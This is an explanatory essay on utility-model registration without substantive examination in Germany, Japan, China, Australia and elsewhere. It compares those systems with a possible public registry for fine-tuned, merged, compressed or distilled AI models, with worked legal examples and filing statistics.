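# Registration without substantive examination: what utility-model systems show about registering modified AI models

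## What utility models and modified AI models are

A utility model is a registered exclusive right for a technical invention. It usually lasts for less time than a patent and is cheaper and easier to obtain. Inventors mostly use it for modest improvements to existing products. In many countries the registration office checks only that the paperwork is in order, and nobody examines the invention's merits unless a dispute arises later.

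People now change AI models in a similar way. They take a model that a company has trained, adapt it for their own purposes and often distribute the result. Some legal scholars would like a public record of such changes, but an office that tried to examine each one in depth would probably fall behind. Utility-model offices have faced the question of whether a registry can keep its entries trustworthy while accepting small changes without judging them since the nineteenth century. No legislature appears to have copied the utility-model design for AI, so the older system can serve only as a comparison. The comparison is imperfect because a utility model gives its owner an exclusive right, while most proposed AI registries would only impose obligations on the people who file.

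### What a patent office checks

*What are patents and what do they protect?*, a short guide from the European Patent Office (EPO), describes a patent as an exchange. The owner can stop others from exploiting an invention commercially without permission, and in return must disclose it fully for the patent office to publish. Protection generally lasts 20 years from the filing date and applies only in the country or region that granted it. Owners usually have to go to court themselves to enforce it, according to the *Frequently Asked Questions* on patents from the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a United Nations agency.

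A patent lets its owner stop others from using an invention, but it does not give the owner permission to use it. A company with a patent on a heart drug can keep rivals from selling the drug, but it still needs a medicines regulator's approval before it can sell the drug.

Before granting a patent, most offices carry out a substantive examination, in which an official checks whether the invention is new and inventive enough compared with earlier technology. If someone claims a kettle whose lid locks while the water boils, the examiner searches older patents and other publications for a kettle with such a lid. If there is none, the examiner considers the inventive step, which is how far the invention goes beyond what would be obvious to a skilled person. The lid might have been obvious to a kettle designer who knew how pressure cookers lock, in which case the application fails. According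 to *Examination and Grant*, a guide from the German Patent and Trade Mark Office (DPMA), examiners in Germany also check whether industry could use the invention and whether the application discloses it well enough for someone to carry it out.

A formality check takes much less work than substantive examination. The official checks that the filing is of the right kind and includes the form, the fee, the description, and the claims, which define what the owner may forbid. The official does not check whether the invention is new, so a forty-year-old kettle design could pass.

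Suthersanen's *Utility models* explains that offices examine applications partly because an exclusive right stifles competition for a time, and partly to stop two people from owning the same invention. Examination is slow, though, and Contreras, Husovec and Rimmer put the average wait for a patent at two to four years in *Utility Models and Other Forms of Sub-patent Protection*.

### What a utility model gives up

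Utility-model laws relax most of the requirements for a patent. According to WIPO's *Utility models*, an invention must always be new, though in some countries it only has to be new locally. The laws may require less of an inventive step than patent law does, or none. Some countries protect only the shape or structure of products and exclude processes, chemicals and software.

In Germany, a utility model costs less to obtain than a patent. Filing online for a utility model costs 30 euros. Registration takes four months on average, according to the 2024 figure in DPMA's *Questions around utility models*. Applying online for a patent costs 40 euros, plus 350 for the examination the DPMA requires before it grants one. A German utility model initially lasts three years, and the owner can extend it to ten by paying further fees, while a patent can last twenty.

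In exchange, the owner gives up certainty. The DPMA warns applicants that utility models face a greater risk of challenge and cancellation than patents, and WIPO notes that other firms may hesitate to license or fund an invention that no one has examined. The original trust problem is that a reader of the register can find out who filed what and when, but not whether the right would survive a challenge.

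### From British ball cocks to three million applications

The first utility-model law was British, though it was later forgotten in Britain. *The Rise and Fall of the United Kingdom's Forgotten Utility Model*, by Bently and Sherman, describes a patent system in the 1830s and 1840s that was nearly unusable for a small inventor. A patent for the whole kingdom required applications in London, Edinburgh and Dublin, and could cost as much as £300 in total. The English part alone needed approval from at least eight offices. The Utility Designs Act of 1843 protected the shape of a useful article for three years, compared with 14 years for a patent. Protection under the Act cost £10 and required a title, two drawings and a description.

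Inventors adopted it quickly. In the first month they registered table lamps, ball cocks, heel tips and sash fastenings. *Five little-known inventors of the Victorian era* (The National Archives, 2023) includes a parasol with eye holes that the umbrella maker William Sangster registered in 1844. By 1850 there were 476 registrations a year, about as many as there were patents.

Contemporaries disagreed about whether the Act was a success. The *Mechanics' Magazine* welcomed it as an act "for making patents cheap", while the patent agent William Carpmael called it "a perfect curse". Bently and Sherman trace the quarrel to a disagreement about what a registration covered. Some commentators thought it protected a mechanical invention much as a patent did, and they judged the Act by how quick, simple and cheap registration was, regardless of what people registered. Others thought it protected only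 the outward form of an object, and they considered most of the entries mistaken and worthless. The statute did not specify how the new right related to patents. An AI registry could face the same dispute if its founding law left that point open.

Britain formally revoked the Act in 1919. Germany had already passed its Utility Model Act, which most writers treat as the prototype, in 1891. Suthersanen describes it as a backlash against strict German patent standards, above all the inventive step. It served "small inventions" such as improvements to clothing, hand tools and housewares, and a later commentator, quoted by Contreras and colleagues, called the right the "patent of the small business man". German registrations from 2021 still include small inventions such as neck pillows, Christmas tree stands and a mobile aid for collecting dog waste. The same light check also admits more complex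 technology. Germany dropped its requirement of a physical, spatial form in 1990, and the 2021 registrations include a communication control chip and an antenna for 5G networks.

Contreras and colleagues count more than 100 countries that now offer some right of this kind, while Suthersanen put the number at about 70. A firm figure is hard to give because the names and rules vary so much. The United States, Britain and Canada have no such right.

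China received 2,950,653 of the world's 3,010,510 utility-model applications in 2022, or 98%. WIPO's *World Intellectual Property Indicators 2025* (2025) reports 3,254,270 applications worldwide for 2024, 97.8% of them from applicants in China. Applicants from all other countries filed about 71,000, of which German applicants filed 6,169, roughly one for every 500 from China. So claims about how unexamined registration works at very large scale are nearly always about China, and the German experience comes from a far smaller system.

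Utility-model applications to the Chinese office fell by 16.81% in 2025, to 2,649,201, according to China IP Law Update's *China 2025 Patent Filing Trends*, a post on a patent lawyer's blog. Grants fell further, by 27.28%. The office gave no reason, but China IP Law Update's *CNIPA Releases 2025 Statistics* (2026) suggests a crackdown on "irregular" filings and a new examination system for utility models as possible causes. China, the largest user of registration without examination, may be moving away from it.

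### Base models and the ways to change them

The model behind a chatbot has two main parts, its architecture and its weights. The architecture determines which calculations the computer carries out and in what order. The weights are the numbers, often billions of them, used in those calculations. During training, the computer works through examples and repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve the model's outputs. Almost everything the model can do comes from its weights, and anyone who has a copy of them can run the model and alter it. Some companies publish their weights, while others keep them private and let customers order changes through an online service.

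A modified model is an AI model made from another, called the base model. The person or organisation that makes the change is the modifier. Hacker and Holweg's *The regulation of fine-tuning* places ways of customising a general-purpose model on a scale from low to high. At the low end, a user writes careful prompts, adjusts a setting such as "temperature" (how varied the answers are), or connects the model to company documents it can use when answering. These methods don't change the weights, so they don't produce a modified model in the sense used here.

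Fine-tuning changes a model's weights by training it further on new data, usually with far less computation than the original training. A law firm might fine-tune a general model on twenty years of its own contracts so that it drafts in the firm's house style.

Low-rank adapters are a way to fine-tune a model with less computing power. The modifier freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones, often a hundredth of the model's size or less. A shop could keep a single base model and switch between two adapters, one for answering complaints and another for writing product descriptions. People often share an adapter as a separate file, but it doesn't work without its base model.

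Merging and compression are both common, but neither appears on Hacker and Holweg's scale. Merging combines the weights of two or more models. The simplest method averages them number by number. A hobbyist with one model that is good at mathematics and another that is good at Japanese can try to combine both skills in one model without further training. The two source models may come from different modifiers.

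Compression makes a model smaller so that it runs on cheaper equipment, such as a phone. The usual method rounds each weight to a less precise value. Other methods delete weights that seem to matter little. The modifier normally wants the behaviour to stay the same, and it mostly does.

Distillation is at the top of Hacker and Holweg's scale. A smaller model learns to mimic a larger one's outputs. The smaller model can have a different architecture and need not contain any of the larger model's weights. Comparing the two sets of weights may therefore not reveal that one model was derived from the other, so a registry would depend on what the modifier chose to disclose.

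Small changes to an AI model can have large effects. Hacker and Holweg take the case of a fine-tuned model that falsely accuses a law professor of a crime, and suppose that the fine-tuning data happened to contain several news reports of similar accusations at the same organisation. No one could have predicted this from the amount of training. Someone has to run a model to learn how it behaves, because a reader can tell almost nothing from its weights. An improved tree stand is easier to judge, since a reader can see most of what it does from its drawings.

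### Granting a right, giving permission, keeping a record

A registry can do three different things. It can grant a right, as a trade mark register does when it reserves a name for one company. It can give permission, as a medical register does when it lets a doctor practise. Or it can record who did what without granting a right or permission, as a register of births does so that everyone can later establish who was born where and to whom.

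Utility-model registers grant a right. They also produce a record, because applicants must describe their inventions to the public to get that right.

Most AI proposals would create a record. Hacker and Holweg want a new database of general-purpose models and their modifications, along with joint testing of base and modified models and better documentation. They argue that a tester can try to reproduce a harmful output on the base model, if someone has kept it. If the base model behaves properly, the fault probably lies in the modification or in how someone used the modified model. The tester needs to know the model's lineage, the chain of base models and changes from which it descends, and a registry could supply it.

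Registration without examination is poorly suited to granting permission. If registering a modified model allowed the modifier to release it, a dangerous model could be in use before any official had looked at it. A wrong entry does less damage by itself when the register only records models, which is one reason to think the utility-model approach could carry over to modified AI models.

Inventors, however, have a stronger incentive to register than people who modify AI models, who lose no right by skipping a registry and save some work. Because an inventor gets no right without registering, inventors file readily, and sometimes too readily. "Irregular" applications made up roughly a tenth of all Chinese patent filings in 2025, a total that includes utility models and designs, according to China IP Law Update. A competitor blocked by a worthless utility model also has a reason to pay for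 a challenge, whereas a false statement about which base model someone used may not get in anyone's way, leaving no one with a similar reason to correct it.

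## How a utility model is registered first and examined later

Suppose Sato, who runs a small household-goods firm in Osaka, has designed a clip that locks coat hangers onto a laundry pole so that the wind can't blow them off. She wants to stop rivals from copying it before next summer. Her clip is a typical candidate for a utility model, because furniture and household goods were among the largest groups of Japanese applications in 2021 (Suzuki, *Utility Models in Japan*).

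### Filing and registration in Japan

Japanese Law Translation's *Utility Model Act* (1959), the government's English version of the statute, sets out the rules Sato has to follow. Her application gives her name and address and includes a description, claims, drawings and a short abstract. The description must be clear enough for a skilled person to make the clip. Drawings, which are optional for a patent, are compulsory for a utility model, according to the Japan Patent Office's *Procedures for Obtaining a Utility Model Right*, and applicants pay the first three years' registration fees when they file.

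The official fees are small. Suzuki gives them as 14,000 yen to file, plus 2,100 yen a year and 100 yen a year for each claim. With three claims, Sato would pay 21,200 yen to file and cover the first three years, about $140 at Suzuki's exchange rate. A patent attorney would charge her roughly 150,000 to 250,000 yen, so most of the cost of this unexamined right is for preparing the application.

An official then checks the application against the "basic requirements". The claimed device must be an article with a shape or structure, or a combination of articles, so a detergent or a method of hanging laundry doesn't qualify. It must not harm public order, morals or health. The claims must follow the prescribed format and be technically related. The papers must contain everything necessary and must not be "extremely unclear", so a vague description can pass. If Sato's application doesn't meet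 these requirements, the office can order her to amend it, and can dismiss it if she doesn't.

This is slightly more than a formality check, because the official has to read the application closely enough to see what kind of thing it describes. The law also requires the clip to be new and not extremely easy to devise, but nobody tests that at this stage. Under Article 14, the office registers every application unless the applicant has abandoned or withdrawn it or the office has dismissed it.

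Few applications fail. Suzuki's annual figures total 76,658 applications and 75,013 registrations from 2011 to 2022, or about 98 registrations for every 100 applications. The office registered slightly more utility models in 2022 than it received applications for, so no long queue is forming, and applicants can expect to wait months rather than years. After registration, the office publishes Sato's name, description, claims and drawings in its gazette. Her exclusive right expires ten years after the filing date.

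### The technical opinion

The following spring, a rival called Mori starts selling a similar clip. Before Sato can enforce her right against him, she has to obtain a technical opinion, Japan's version of an evaluation report, and present it to him with a warning. The Japan Patent Attorneys Association's guide *What is the target of protection by utility model registration?* (2024) describes the rule as a guard against the abuse of unexamined rights.

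Anyone can request a technical opinion once an application is on file. Mori could have requested one before he made his first clip. An examiner searches earlier documents and assesses each claim separately. Nobody can withdraw a request, even an owner who now expects an unfavorable opinion. The office announces the request in its gazette and sends the owner a copy of any opinion a rival obtains.

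The examiner might find a 1990s catalogue that shows a clip that grips a hanger but has no lock. Sato's broadest claim covers any clip that holds a hanger on a pole, so it would fail, but a narrower claim to the lock might survive. She can narrow her claims only once, within two months of receiving the first opinion.

Even with a favourable opinion, the registration may be invalid, because the opinion covers earlier applications and devices that appeared in publications or online, but not devices that people knew or used without documenting them. If a market trader had sold the same clip for years without anyone documenting it, Sato's registration would be invalid and the opinion might still be favourable. Suzuki also cites a 1999 Tokyo District Court decision for the view that such an opinion doesn't by itself determine whether the right is valid.

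### Enforcing the right and paying if it falls

Sato must show Mori an opinion, but it need not be favourable. She could warn him with a negative one and still sue, but she would be giving him the examiner's arguments against her.

If Mori keeps selling, Sato can ask a court for an injunction and damages. To get damages, she has to prove that he infringed deliberately or negligently. This is easier for a patent owner, because the Government of Japan's *Patent Act* presumes that an infringer was negligent. The Utility Model Act applies many provisions of that law, but not this presumption.

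Mori can ask the patent office for an invalidation trial, in which three or occasionally five administrative judges decide whether the registration is valid. Either side can appeal to the Intellectual Property High Court. Mori can also argue in Sato's lawsuit that the registration is invalid, and if the court agrees, she can't enforce it against him. The Utility Model Act contains no presumption that a registered right is valid, but in practice Mori has to raise the objection and find the evidence for it.

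Suppose that Mori pulled his clips from the shops for a summer after Sato's warning, and then won the invalidation trial. Under Article 29-3 of the Utility Model Act, Sato must compensate him for the loss unless she relied on a favourable technical opinion or took considerable care before acting. Because these are exceptions to a general liability, she has the burden of showing that one applies. She may also have to pay if she later narrows her claims and Mori's clip falls outside them.

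An owner incurs this liability only by sending warnings or suing. Sato could keep a worthless registration for ten years and owe nobody anything, even if cautious rivals read the gazette and stayed away. The Japanese design works best when an owner wants to use the right against someone, because the law can require an examination first. Someone who registers a modified AI model because of a legal duty has no such right to enforce, so a legislature that wanted to defer examination of these models would have to choose another trigger, such as a complaint or an accident.

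The safeguards also burden owners whose rights are valid. According to Suzuki, a research committee that the Japan Patent Attorneys Association set up in 2021 found the rights hard to exercise because they are unstable and owners must first present an opinion. The committee recommended bringing back substantive examination, either for every application or as an option.

### Cancellation and the invalidity defence in Germany

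In Germany, Sato could sue without obtaining an opinion. The German act, in the Japan Patent Office's English text (*Germany Utility Model Law*, 2021), requires the DPMA to register any application that meets the formal requirements and expressly rules out examining it for novelty, inventive step or industrial use. In 2025, a German patent took an average of 3.1 years from examination request to grant, according to the DPMA's *2025 at a glance*, compared with about four months for a utility model.

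Utility-model applications fail a little more often in Germany than in Japan. The German patent office (DPMA) concluded 51,262 utility-model procedures from 2021 to 2025, and just under 90% ended in registration. The remainder includes withdrawn applications. By comparison, only 53% of the patent examinations the office concluded in 2025 ended in a grant.

Anyone can ask the DPMA to search for earlier publications relevant to a utility model. The office passes on what it finds "without any guarantee of completeness", and the act doesn't require the examiner to judge validity. The search is therefore less useful to a court than a Japanese technical opinion would be, though it may deter an owner from filing a hopeless lawsuit.

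Under section 13 of the German act, registration gives no protection if anyone would be entitled to have the utility model cancelled. When Mori objects that the clip was old or obvious, the court hearing Sato's claim must therefore decide whether it was. In a patent case, by contrast, a German infringement court must treat the patent as valid until another body revokes it. In a utility-model case, the accused firm will still usually be the one that looks for the earlier technology and brings it to court.

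Mori can also attack the registration directly. The DPMA charges 300 euros for a cancellation request and accepts one from anybody, even someone with no economic interest. He has to give reasons and should cite the earlier technology he relies on, so he carries the initial burden. Sato then has one month to object. If she doesn't, the office cancels the registration without examining the clip, which makes it easy to remove rights their owners no longer care about. If she objects, a lawyer and two patent examiners decide the case, usually after a hearing, and the loser normally pays the costs.

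A court can pause a lawsuit while the DPMA considers a cancellation request, and must pause it if the court thinks the registration is invalid. If the cancellation request fails, the result binds the court only in a dispute between the same parties. Another rival could still challenge the clip with better evidence.

The German act has no general counterpart to Japan's Article 29-3. It requires owners to compensate others for particular intrusions, such as an inspection that reveals no infringement or an unjustified customs seizure. A rival harmed by a groundless warning has to rely on the general law of damages.

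### Evaluation reports and invalidation in China

China's patent office, the China National Intellectual Property Administration (CNIPA), granted about 1,461,000 utility models in 2025, according to China IP Law Update's *CNIPA January 2026 Press Conference* (2026). Applications go through a preliminary examination, which China IP Law Update describes as a formality review. Since a reform took effect in 2024, examiners can also object to an obvious lack of inventiveness, a change discussed in Lung Tin's *Revisions of the Implementing Regulations of the Patent Law*.

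Sato would not automatically need an evaluation report before suing in China, but a court or an administrative enforcement body may require her to produce one under Article 66 of the *Patent Law of China (2020)*, published in English by China Justice Observer. CNIPA writes the report after a search, and the court treats it as evidence. Either side can also submit a report without being asked. According to Mondaq's *Promoting Innovation with Enhanced Protection and Enforcement Measurements*, an owner who offers an open licence, available to anyone at a stated price, must provide a report with the offer.

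The report can affect how quickly a case moves. If the owner refuses without good reason to produce one, rules from the Supreme People's Court (2020) let a judge pause the case or hold the refusal against the owner. If Mori asks CNIPA to invalidate the utility model before his deadline for answering the lawsuit, the court will normally wait for the result. But it may carry on if Sato has a report that found no ground for invalidity, which makes it harder for Mori to delay the case.

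Of the three countries, China comes closest to presuming that an unexamined registration is valid. Its infringement courts don't rule on validity, and they treat a utility model as valid until CNIPA declares it invalid. Anyone may ask CNIPA to do so, but the challenger has to supply the grounds and evidence. The losing side can take CNIPA's decision to court.

The prior-art defence softens this considerably. If Mori proves that his clip uses technology that was public before Sato filed, he doesn't infringe. He could show the court that the 1990s catalogue contains the clip he sells. The court compares his product with the catalogue and doesn't have to decide whether Sato's claims are valid. Mori wins, but Sato's utility model stays on the register, where it may trouble the next rival who hasn't seen the catalogue.

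Chinese law is also more lenient than Japanese law towards an owner whose right is later invalidated. Under Article 47 of the Patent Law, an invalidated right counts as never having existed, but infringement judgments already carried out generally stand. The owner has to compensate others for losses caused in bad faith, and may have to refund money if keeping it would be clearly unfair. To get compensation for losses in China, Mori would have to show that Sato acted in bad faith, while in Japan Sato would have to show that she had acted with care or relied on a favourable opinion.

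### Covering the wait for a patent

Many applicants want a patent eventually and use a utility model to protect themselves in the meantime. Germany offers the most flexible way to do this, called branching-off. Suppose Sato applies for a German patent in March 2026 and a copy of her clip appears the following February. She can then file a utility-model application for the same invention and claim the March 2026 filing date. She could have a registered right by the summer, perhaps two years before the patent office decides on her patent application.

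The earlier date matters because an invention must be new when its owner files. By February 2027 Sato may have been selling the clip for months, and her own sales could count as earlier technology against a fresh application. Germany ignores the applicant's own disclosures for only six months. Branching-off avoids the problem if both applications concern the same invention, although German lawyers disagree about how closely the two texts must match.

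The option stays open until two months after the end of the month in which the patent procedure and any third-party opposition finish, but no longer than ten years from the patent filing. Sato can keep the utility model after she gets the patent. The DPMA received 1,139 branched-off applications in 2025, about 10% of all its utility-model applications.

Chinese applicants have to plan further ahead, because dual filing requires them to apply for a utility model and an invention patent for the same invention on the same day. CNIPA can grant the utility model first while the patent application waits for substantive examination. If the patent succeeds, Article 9 of the Patent Law requires the applicant to give up the utility model, if it's still in force, before receiving the patent, so the owner stays protected throughout without holding both rights at once.

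Suzuki explains that in Japan an owner can instead file a patent application based on a registered utility model within three years of the original filing and keep the original date. But she has to waive the utility model when she files, so she has no registered right while the examiner considers the application. Under the Patent Act, she also can no longer file once she requests a technical opinion herself. If Mori requests one, she has 30 days from the office's first notice to decide. Sato must therefore choose between pursuing a copier now and trying for a stronger right later.

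An AI registry could use the same two stages, accepting a brief entry when a modifier releases a model and replacing that entry after fuller testing. Inventors move to the second stage because a patent is worth more to them than a utility model. A modifier who gains nothing from fuller testing would need a deadline or some other reason to complete it.

### How often anyone checks

Only a small share of the utility models in each register undergo deferred examination. The DPMA received 1,285 valid search requests in 2025, about one for every nine utility-model applications. Taiwan also offers evaluation reports, and TIPO's *Patent Statistics* records 64 requests for them in December 2025, when the office issued 1,151 utility models, or about one request for every 18 new rights. Neither figure shows how many searches or reports were unfavourable.

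Formal challenges are rarer still:

| | New utility models | Challenges | Challenges per 1,000 new utility models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, 2025 | 9,750 | 59 | 6 |
| China, 2024 | about 2 million | 3,887 | 2 |
| Taiwan, December 2025 | 1,151 | 17 | 15 |

The figure for Chinese challenges comes from CNIPA, and the Chinese grant figure is derived from the 2025 total and the 27% fall that preceded it. The ratios are only a rough guide, because people can challenge older rights as well as new ones, and a single month in Taiwan may be unusual. The 59 challenges amount to fewer than one for every thousand of the 62,944 German utility models in force at the end of 2025.

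A low rate could mean that most registrations are sound, that most protect products nobody wants to copy, or that rivals find it cheaper to design around a doubtful right than to attack it. These counts don't show which explanation is right, but they do show that a typical registration is unlikely to face a formal challenge to its validity.

The DPMA concluded 73 cancellation proceedings in 2025, and CNIPA concluded 4,080 utility-model invalidation cases in 2024. These totals combine successful and failed challenges, so we can't calculate a cancellation rate from them.

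German patents offer a partial comparison, because the DPMA does publish the outcomes of oppositions, the challenges that third parties can bring soon after a patent is granted. It concluded 1,382 oppositions from 2021 to 2025. It revoked the patent in 390 of them (28%) and upheld it, sometimes after amendment, in 55%. All these patents had passed a substantive examination. Unexamined utility models might do worse when challenged, but the patent figures can't show by how much.

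A cancellation rate for utility models also wouldn't measure how much of the register is invalid, because challenged rights aren't a random sample. Mori will pay for a challenge only if Sato's right gets in his way and he thinks he can win. Someone who has found an old catalogue with the same clip is more likely to file than someone who has searched and found nothing. This makes the cancellation rate among challenged rights higher than the share of invalid rights on the register.

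Settlements can instead lower the cancellation rate. If the catalogue is strong enough evidence against her, Sato may drop her claim as soon as Mori sends her a copy, and the weakest rights then never reach a decision. Challenged rights are also likely to be worth more than average, since few people spend money fighting over a product that doesn't sell. If the DPMA cancelled half of the utility models that people challenged, the invalid share of all 62,944 could still be much higher or lower than half. To measure that share, the office would have to examine a random sample of registrations.

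## How low the bar for a utility model is

When someone challenges Sato's clip, the result depends on how far the law requires an invention to go beyond earlier technology. Suppose the old catalogue shows a clip that grips a hanger on a pole, and Sato has added a spring catch to stop the wind from opening it. Suitcase makers have used similar catches for decades, but nobody has put one on a laundry clip before. Her clip is therefore new, but it may still be too small an advance for the registration to survive.

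A patent examiner would probably refuse the clip as obvious, because a designer whose clips kept blowing open would look at how other products stay shut and would easily think of a suitcase.

### One spring catch, four tests

In Japan, a utility model fails if a skilled person could have devised it "extremely easily", while a patent application fails if the invention was merely easy. Sato might therefore meet the utility-model standard, since shrinking the catch and fitting it to a round pole may have been easy without being extremely easy. In practice, the word "extremely" may not help her. Suzuki reports that a patent attorneys' committee saw no real difference in how the patent office applies the two standards and asked for new guidelines that would give the word some effect.

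Chinese law requires a utility model to have "substantive features" and to represent "progress". For an invention patent, the features must be prominent and the progress notable. Those adjectives are vague, but China's examination guidelines also limit the evidence. Prud'homme's *Heterogeneities in Utility Model Accessibility* reports that an examiner assessing a utility model should normally use only one or two earlier documents and consider fewer technical fields. If the examiner looks only at laundry goods, the suitcase catch can't be used against Sato's clip, and the clip passes. If another firm's clothes peg had the same catch, the peg and the catalogue together could defeat her.

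The German Utility Model Act requires an inventive step but doesn't define it, and lawyers long understood it to be smaller than the step required for a patent. In June 2006 the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, rejected that reading in *Demonstrationsschrank* ("demonstration cabinet") and held that utility models must meet the same inventive-step requirement as patents. The two tests still differ slightly, because the Utility Model Act disregards public use outside Germany. That difference doesn't help Sato, because suitcases are widely sold in Germany. Her catch might have passed before 2006 but would probably fail now.

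Three weeks later, Austria's Supreme Court ruled the other way on very similar statutes and kept the lower bar. Yet Prud'homme reports that Austria assesses utility models and patents in much the same way in practice. So in both Austria and Japan, the official bar is lower than the one people apply. Critics attacked the German ruling on legal grounds, and Prud'homme adds that it seems to have discouraged German firms from filing. His evidence for this is correspondence with a German patent office official, which is weaker than a comparison of filings would be.

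Australia had the lowest bar of the four. It introduced its version of the utility model, the innovation patent, in 2001 and has since abolished it. An invention had an "innovative step" unless it differed from earlier technology only "in ways that make no substantial contribution to the working of the invention". Sato's catch would have passed because it keeps the clip shut, even though every suitcase has one. If she had merely painted the clip, she would probably have failed.

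### The roadside post

The first serious dispute over the Australian test concerned a roadside post. Delnorth's post was made of sheet spring steel, so it could bend through 90 degrees when a car hit it and then spring back. In February 2006 Delnorth sued a competitor, Dura-Post, for infringing its innovation patent on the post. During the case Delnorth obtained two more innovation patents, apparently to fix weaknesses in its original claim, and added them to the lawsuit.

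Dura-Post found a 1960s American patent, by an inventor named Pellowski, for a springy steel highway marker. Dura-Post argued that Delnorth's only real idea was to make roadside posts out of spring steel. Delnorth's claims also mentioned a hole showing how deep to drive the post, a tapered end and a barb to hold it in the ground, but Delnorth admitted that people in the trade already knew about depth marks, tapers and barbs.

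In the Federal Court of Australia's *Delnorth Pty Ltd v Dura-Post (Aust) Pty Ltd* (2008), Justice Gyles upheld most of the claims anyway. He compared each one separately with Pellowski's marker and looked for a difference that affected how the post worked. The marker hole was enough because it helps a road crew install the post at the right depth, and so were the barb, the taper and some strengthening ribs. "Obviousness does not come into the issue," he wrote. He rejected a claim that relied on a surface coating, because the coating contributed too little, and the broadest claims, which covered little more than a bendable steel post.

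An appeal bench of the Federal Court of Australia agreed with him in *Dura-Post (Aust) Pty Ltd v Delnorth Pty Ltd* (2009). The country's highest court then refused to hear a further appeal, as IP Whiteboard reported in *High Court refuses special leave in innovation patent case* (2009).

These rulings made claims hard to challenge. Dura-Post had the burden of proof, and the court had to consider each earlier document separately unless a skilled person would treat several as one source. Dura-Post therefore couldn't combine the steel strip from Pellowski with the marker hole from an ordinary post, although an examiner could combine documents in that way to refuse a patent. An owner could save a claim by adding any useful feature missing from the document it was compared with, however common that feature was elsewhere. A rival could avoid the narrower claim by leaving the feature out, but its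 post would be worse without a depth mark or barb.

Its founder's earlier post didn't help Dura-Post's case either. Around 1999 the founder, Peter Turner, and a farmer friend had built a spring-steel post modelled on the slat of a venetian blind. They lost interest and later mislaid the post. Turner had shown it to a supplier, but Justice Gyles found that the supplier had a duty to keep it confidential, so Turner had never made it public. There was also no good evidence that the post had a marker hole.

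The Advisory Council on Intellectual Property, in its *Review of the Innovation Patent System* (2015), told the Australian government that the test for an innovation patent was "effectively no more than a novelty test". It found that defendants had extreme difficulty invalidating these patents, even though a patent had to pass a substantive examination before its owner could sue. By the end of 2013 the office had received 4,025 requests for examination and certified 2,867 of the patents. Examiners could reject copies and cosmetic changes, but the law gave them no ground for rejecting an obvious improvement. An AI registry that inspected entries only after a complaint would have the same problem if its rules gave inspectors no clear standard that an entry could fail.

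Delnorth had also applied for an ordinary patent on the post, under the higher test of inventive step. In 2009 the patent office found that all 32 claims failed that test. Delnorth appealed, but Dura-Post became insolvent and withdrew its opposition before the hearing. With no evidence against the application, the Federal Court of Australia ordered the office to grant the patent in *Delnorth Pty Ltd v Dura-Post (Aust) Pty Ltd (Administrator Appointed)* (2010). The day after granting it, the office announced that it would re-examine the patent, and in 2011 it revoked many of the claims. A Federal Court judge restored them in *Delnorth Pty Ltd v Commissioner of Patents* (2013).

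The broadest of the restored claims was essentially the one that had failed the easier test in 2008. Spruson & Ferguson's *Federal Court finds inventive step where there is no innovative step* (2013), written by Delnorth's lawyers, explains why. The easier test counted any published document, while the harder test then counted only those a skilled person could reasonably have been expected to find. The evidence didn't show that an Australian post designer would have come across old American patents. A reform in April 2013 removed that limit for later cases. How high the bar is therefore depends partly on which documents an examiner may use, as it does in China.

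### Choosing the bar and choosing when to examine

A country can set a low bar and still examine every application, or set a high one and examine none.

| | Bar as high as for a patent | Lower bar |
|---|---|---|
| **Registration without full examination** | Germany since 2006; France | China; Japan since 1993; Australia's innovation patent |
| **Full examination first** | Ordinary patents | Japan from 1959 to 1993 |

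The table is based on the legal rules, so Japan appears under the lower bar even though its examiners may not apply a lower bar in practice. China belongs in the top row with a qualification, because its examiners also reject utility models that obviously lack novelty or inventiveness. Many other countries examine utility models fully before granting them. Prud'homme cites a 2011 list that includes Brazil, Mexico, Poland and South Korea.

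Skipping examination and setting a low bar cause different problems. Without examination, a register fills with rights that may not survive a dispute. In Germany, Sato can register her obvious catch within months, but Mori can have the registration cancelled if he is willing to pay for a challenge. A low bar fills the register with small rights that do survive. In Australia, Mori could have paid for the challenge and lost, because the registration was valid. Examining every application first would not have helped him.

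Some evidence suggests that applicants don't want utility models to be as easy as possible to get. Prud'homme compared 25 economies from 1980 to 2014 and found that filings were highest where utility models were moderately easy to get, and lower where they were very easy or very hard to get. The pattern held when he left out China's very large totals. He reasons that a right with almost no requirements is worth too little to justify its cost. But his index adds together the rules on novelty, inventive step, examination and opposition, so the result can't show which of them matters most. The index also records only whether a country requires an inventive step, so it would score the Japanese and German tests the same.

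### From the shape of a tool to the subject matter of patents

Early utility-model laws also limited what an owner could protect. Japan's act of 1905 covered a practical "device" relating to the shape, structure or combination of industrial articles. Critics complained that a device was hard to distinguish from a patentable invention, so in 1921 the legislature substituted "type", which meant an article's external form. In 1959 it went back to "device" and defined the word as a technical idea. A patentable invention is now a "highly advanced" creation of technical ideas. A device is also a creation of technical ideas, but it need not be highly advanced and must concern the form of an article.

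Suzuki recounts that this overlap led some people in the 1950s to call for abolishing the utility-model system. The government replied that small firms used the system heavily. It also feared that without it, modest inventions would move into the patent system and lower its standard.

Germany later dropped its requirement of a physical form. Australia went further, letting innovation patents cover almost anything a patent could except plants, animals and the biological processes for producing them. The Advisory Council knew of no other developed country that protected processes at a lower standard than it required for patents.

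When the two rights cover the same things, a company can use the easier one for an invention that has failed as a patent. Japanese law expressly lets an applicant convert a patent application into a utility-model application within three months of an examiner's first refusal. In Australia, the Advisory Council looked at a small sample of innovation patents that owners had split off from patent applications. In five cases the patent examiner had already rejected similar claims for lack of an inventive step, and the council considered these innovation patents a proper use of the system. In four others, nearly identical claims had been accepted for a patent, so the owner didn't need the easier right.

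Companies also use utility models while they wait for a patent. German applicants branch a utility model off from their patent application, and Chinese applicants file for both on the same day. In Australia, companies could also aim the claims at a particular competitor's products. Britax, which makes child car seats, split nine innovation patents off from one patent application and wrote some of the claims to cover seats that its competitor Infa-Secure had redesigned to avoid infringement.

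By August 2012 Apple held 98 certified innovation patents, more than twice as many as anyone else. The council noticed that large companies obtained more of these patents after the 2008 *Delnorth* judgment. The judgment may have encouraged those companies, but Apple and the gaming-machine maker Aristocrat had started building up their holdings in 2007.

These companies accumulated registrations because they could use each one against a competitor. A modifier who must register would instead have a reason to describe several changed models as one.

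### Whether a fine-tuned model could qualify

A modifier could rarely protect a fine-tuned model as a utility model. In Japan the weights would fail the first check because a set of numbers isn't an article with a shape or structure, and the fine-tuning procedure would fail because it's a method. China also limits utility models to the shape and structure of products. The EPO's *China Patent Examination Guidelines 2026* says that China's new guidelines, in force since January 2026, clarify how examiners should assess AI inventions, but the guidelines don't change that statutory limit. A modifier in China would have to apply for an invention patent and go through full examination.

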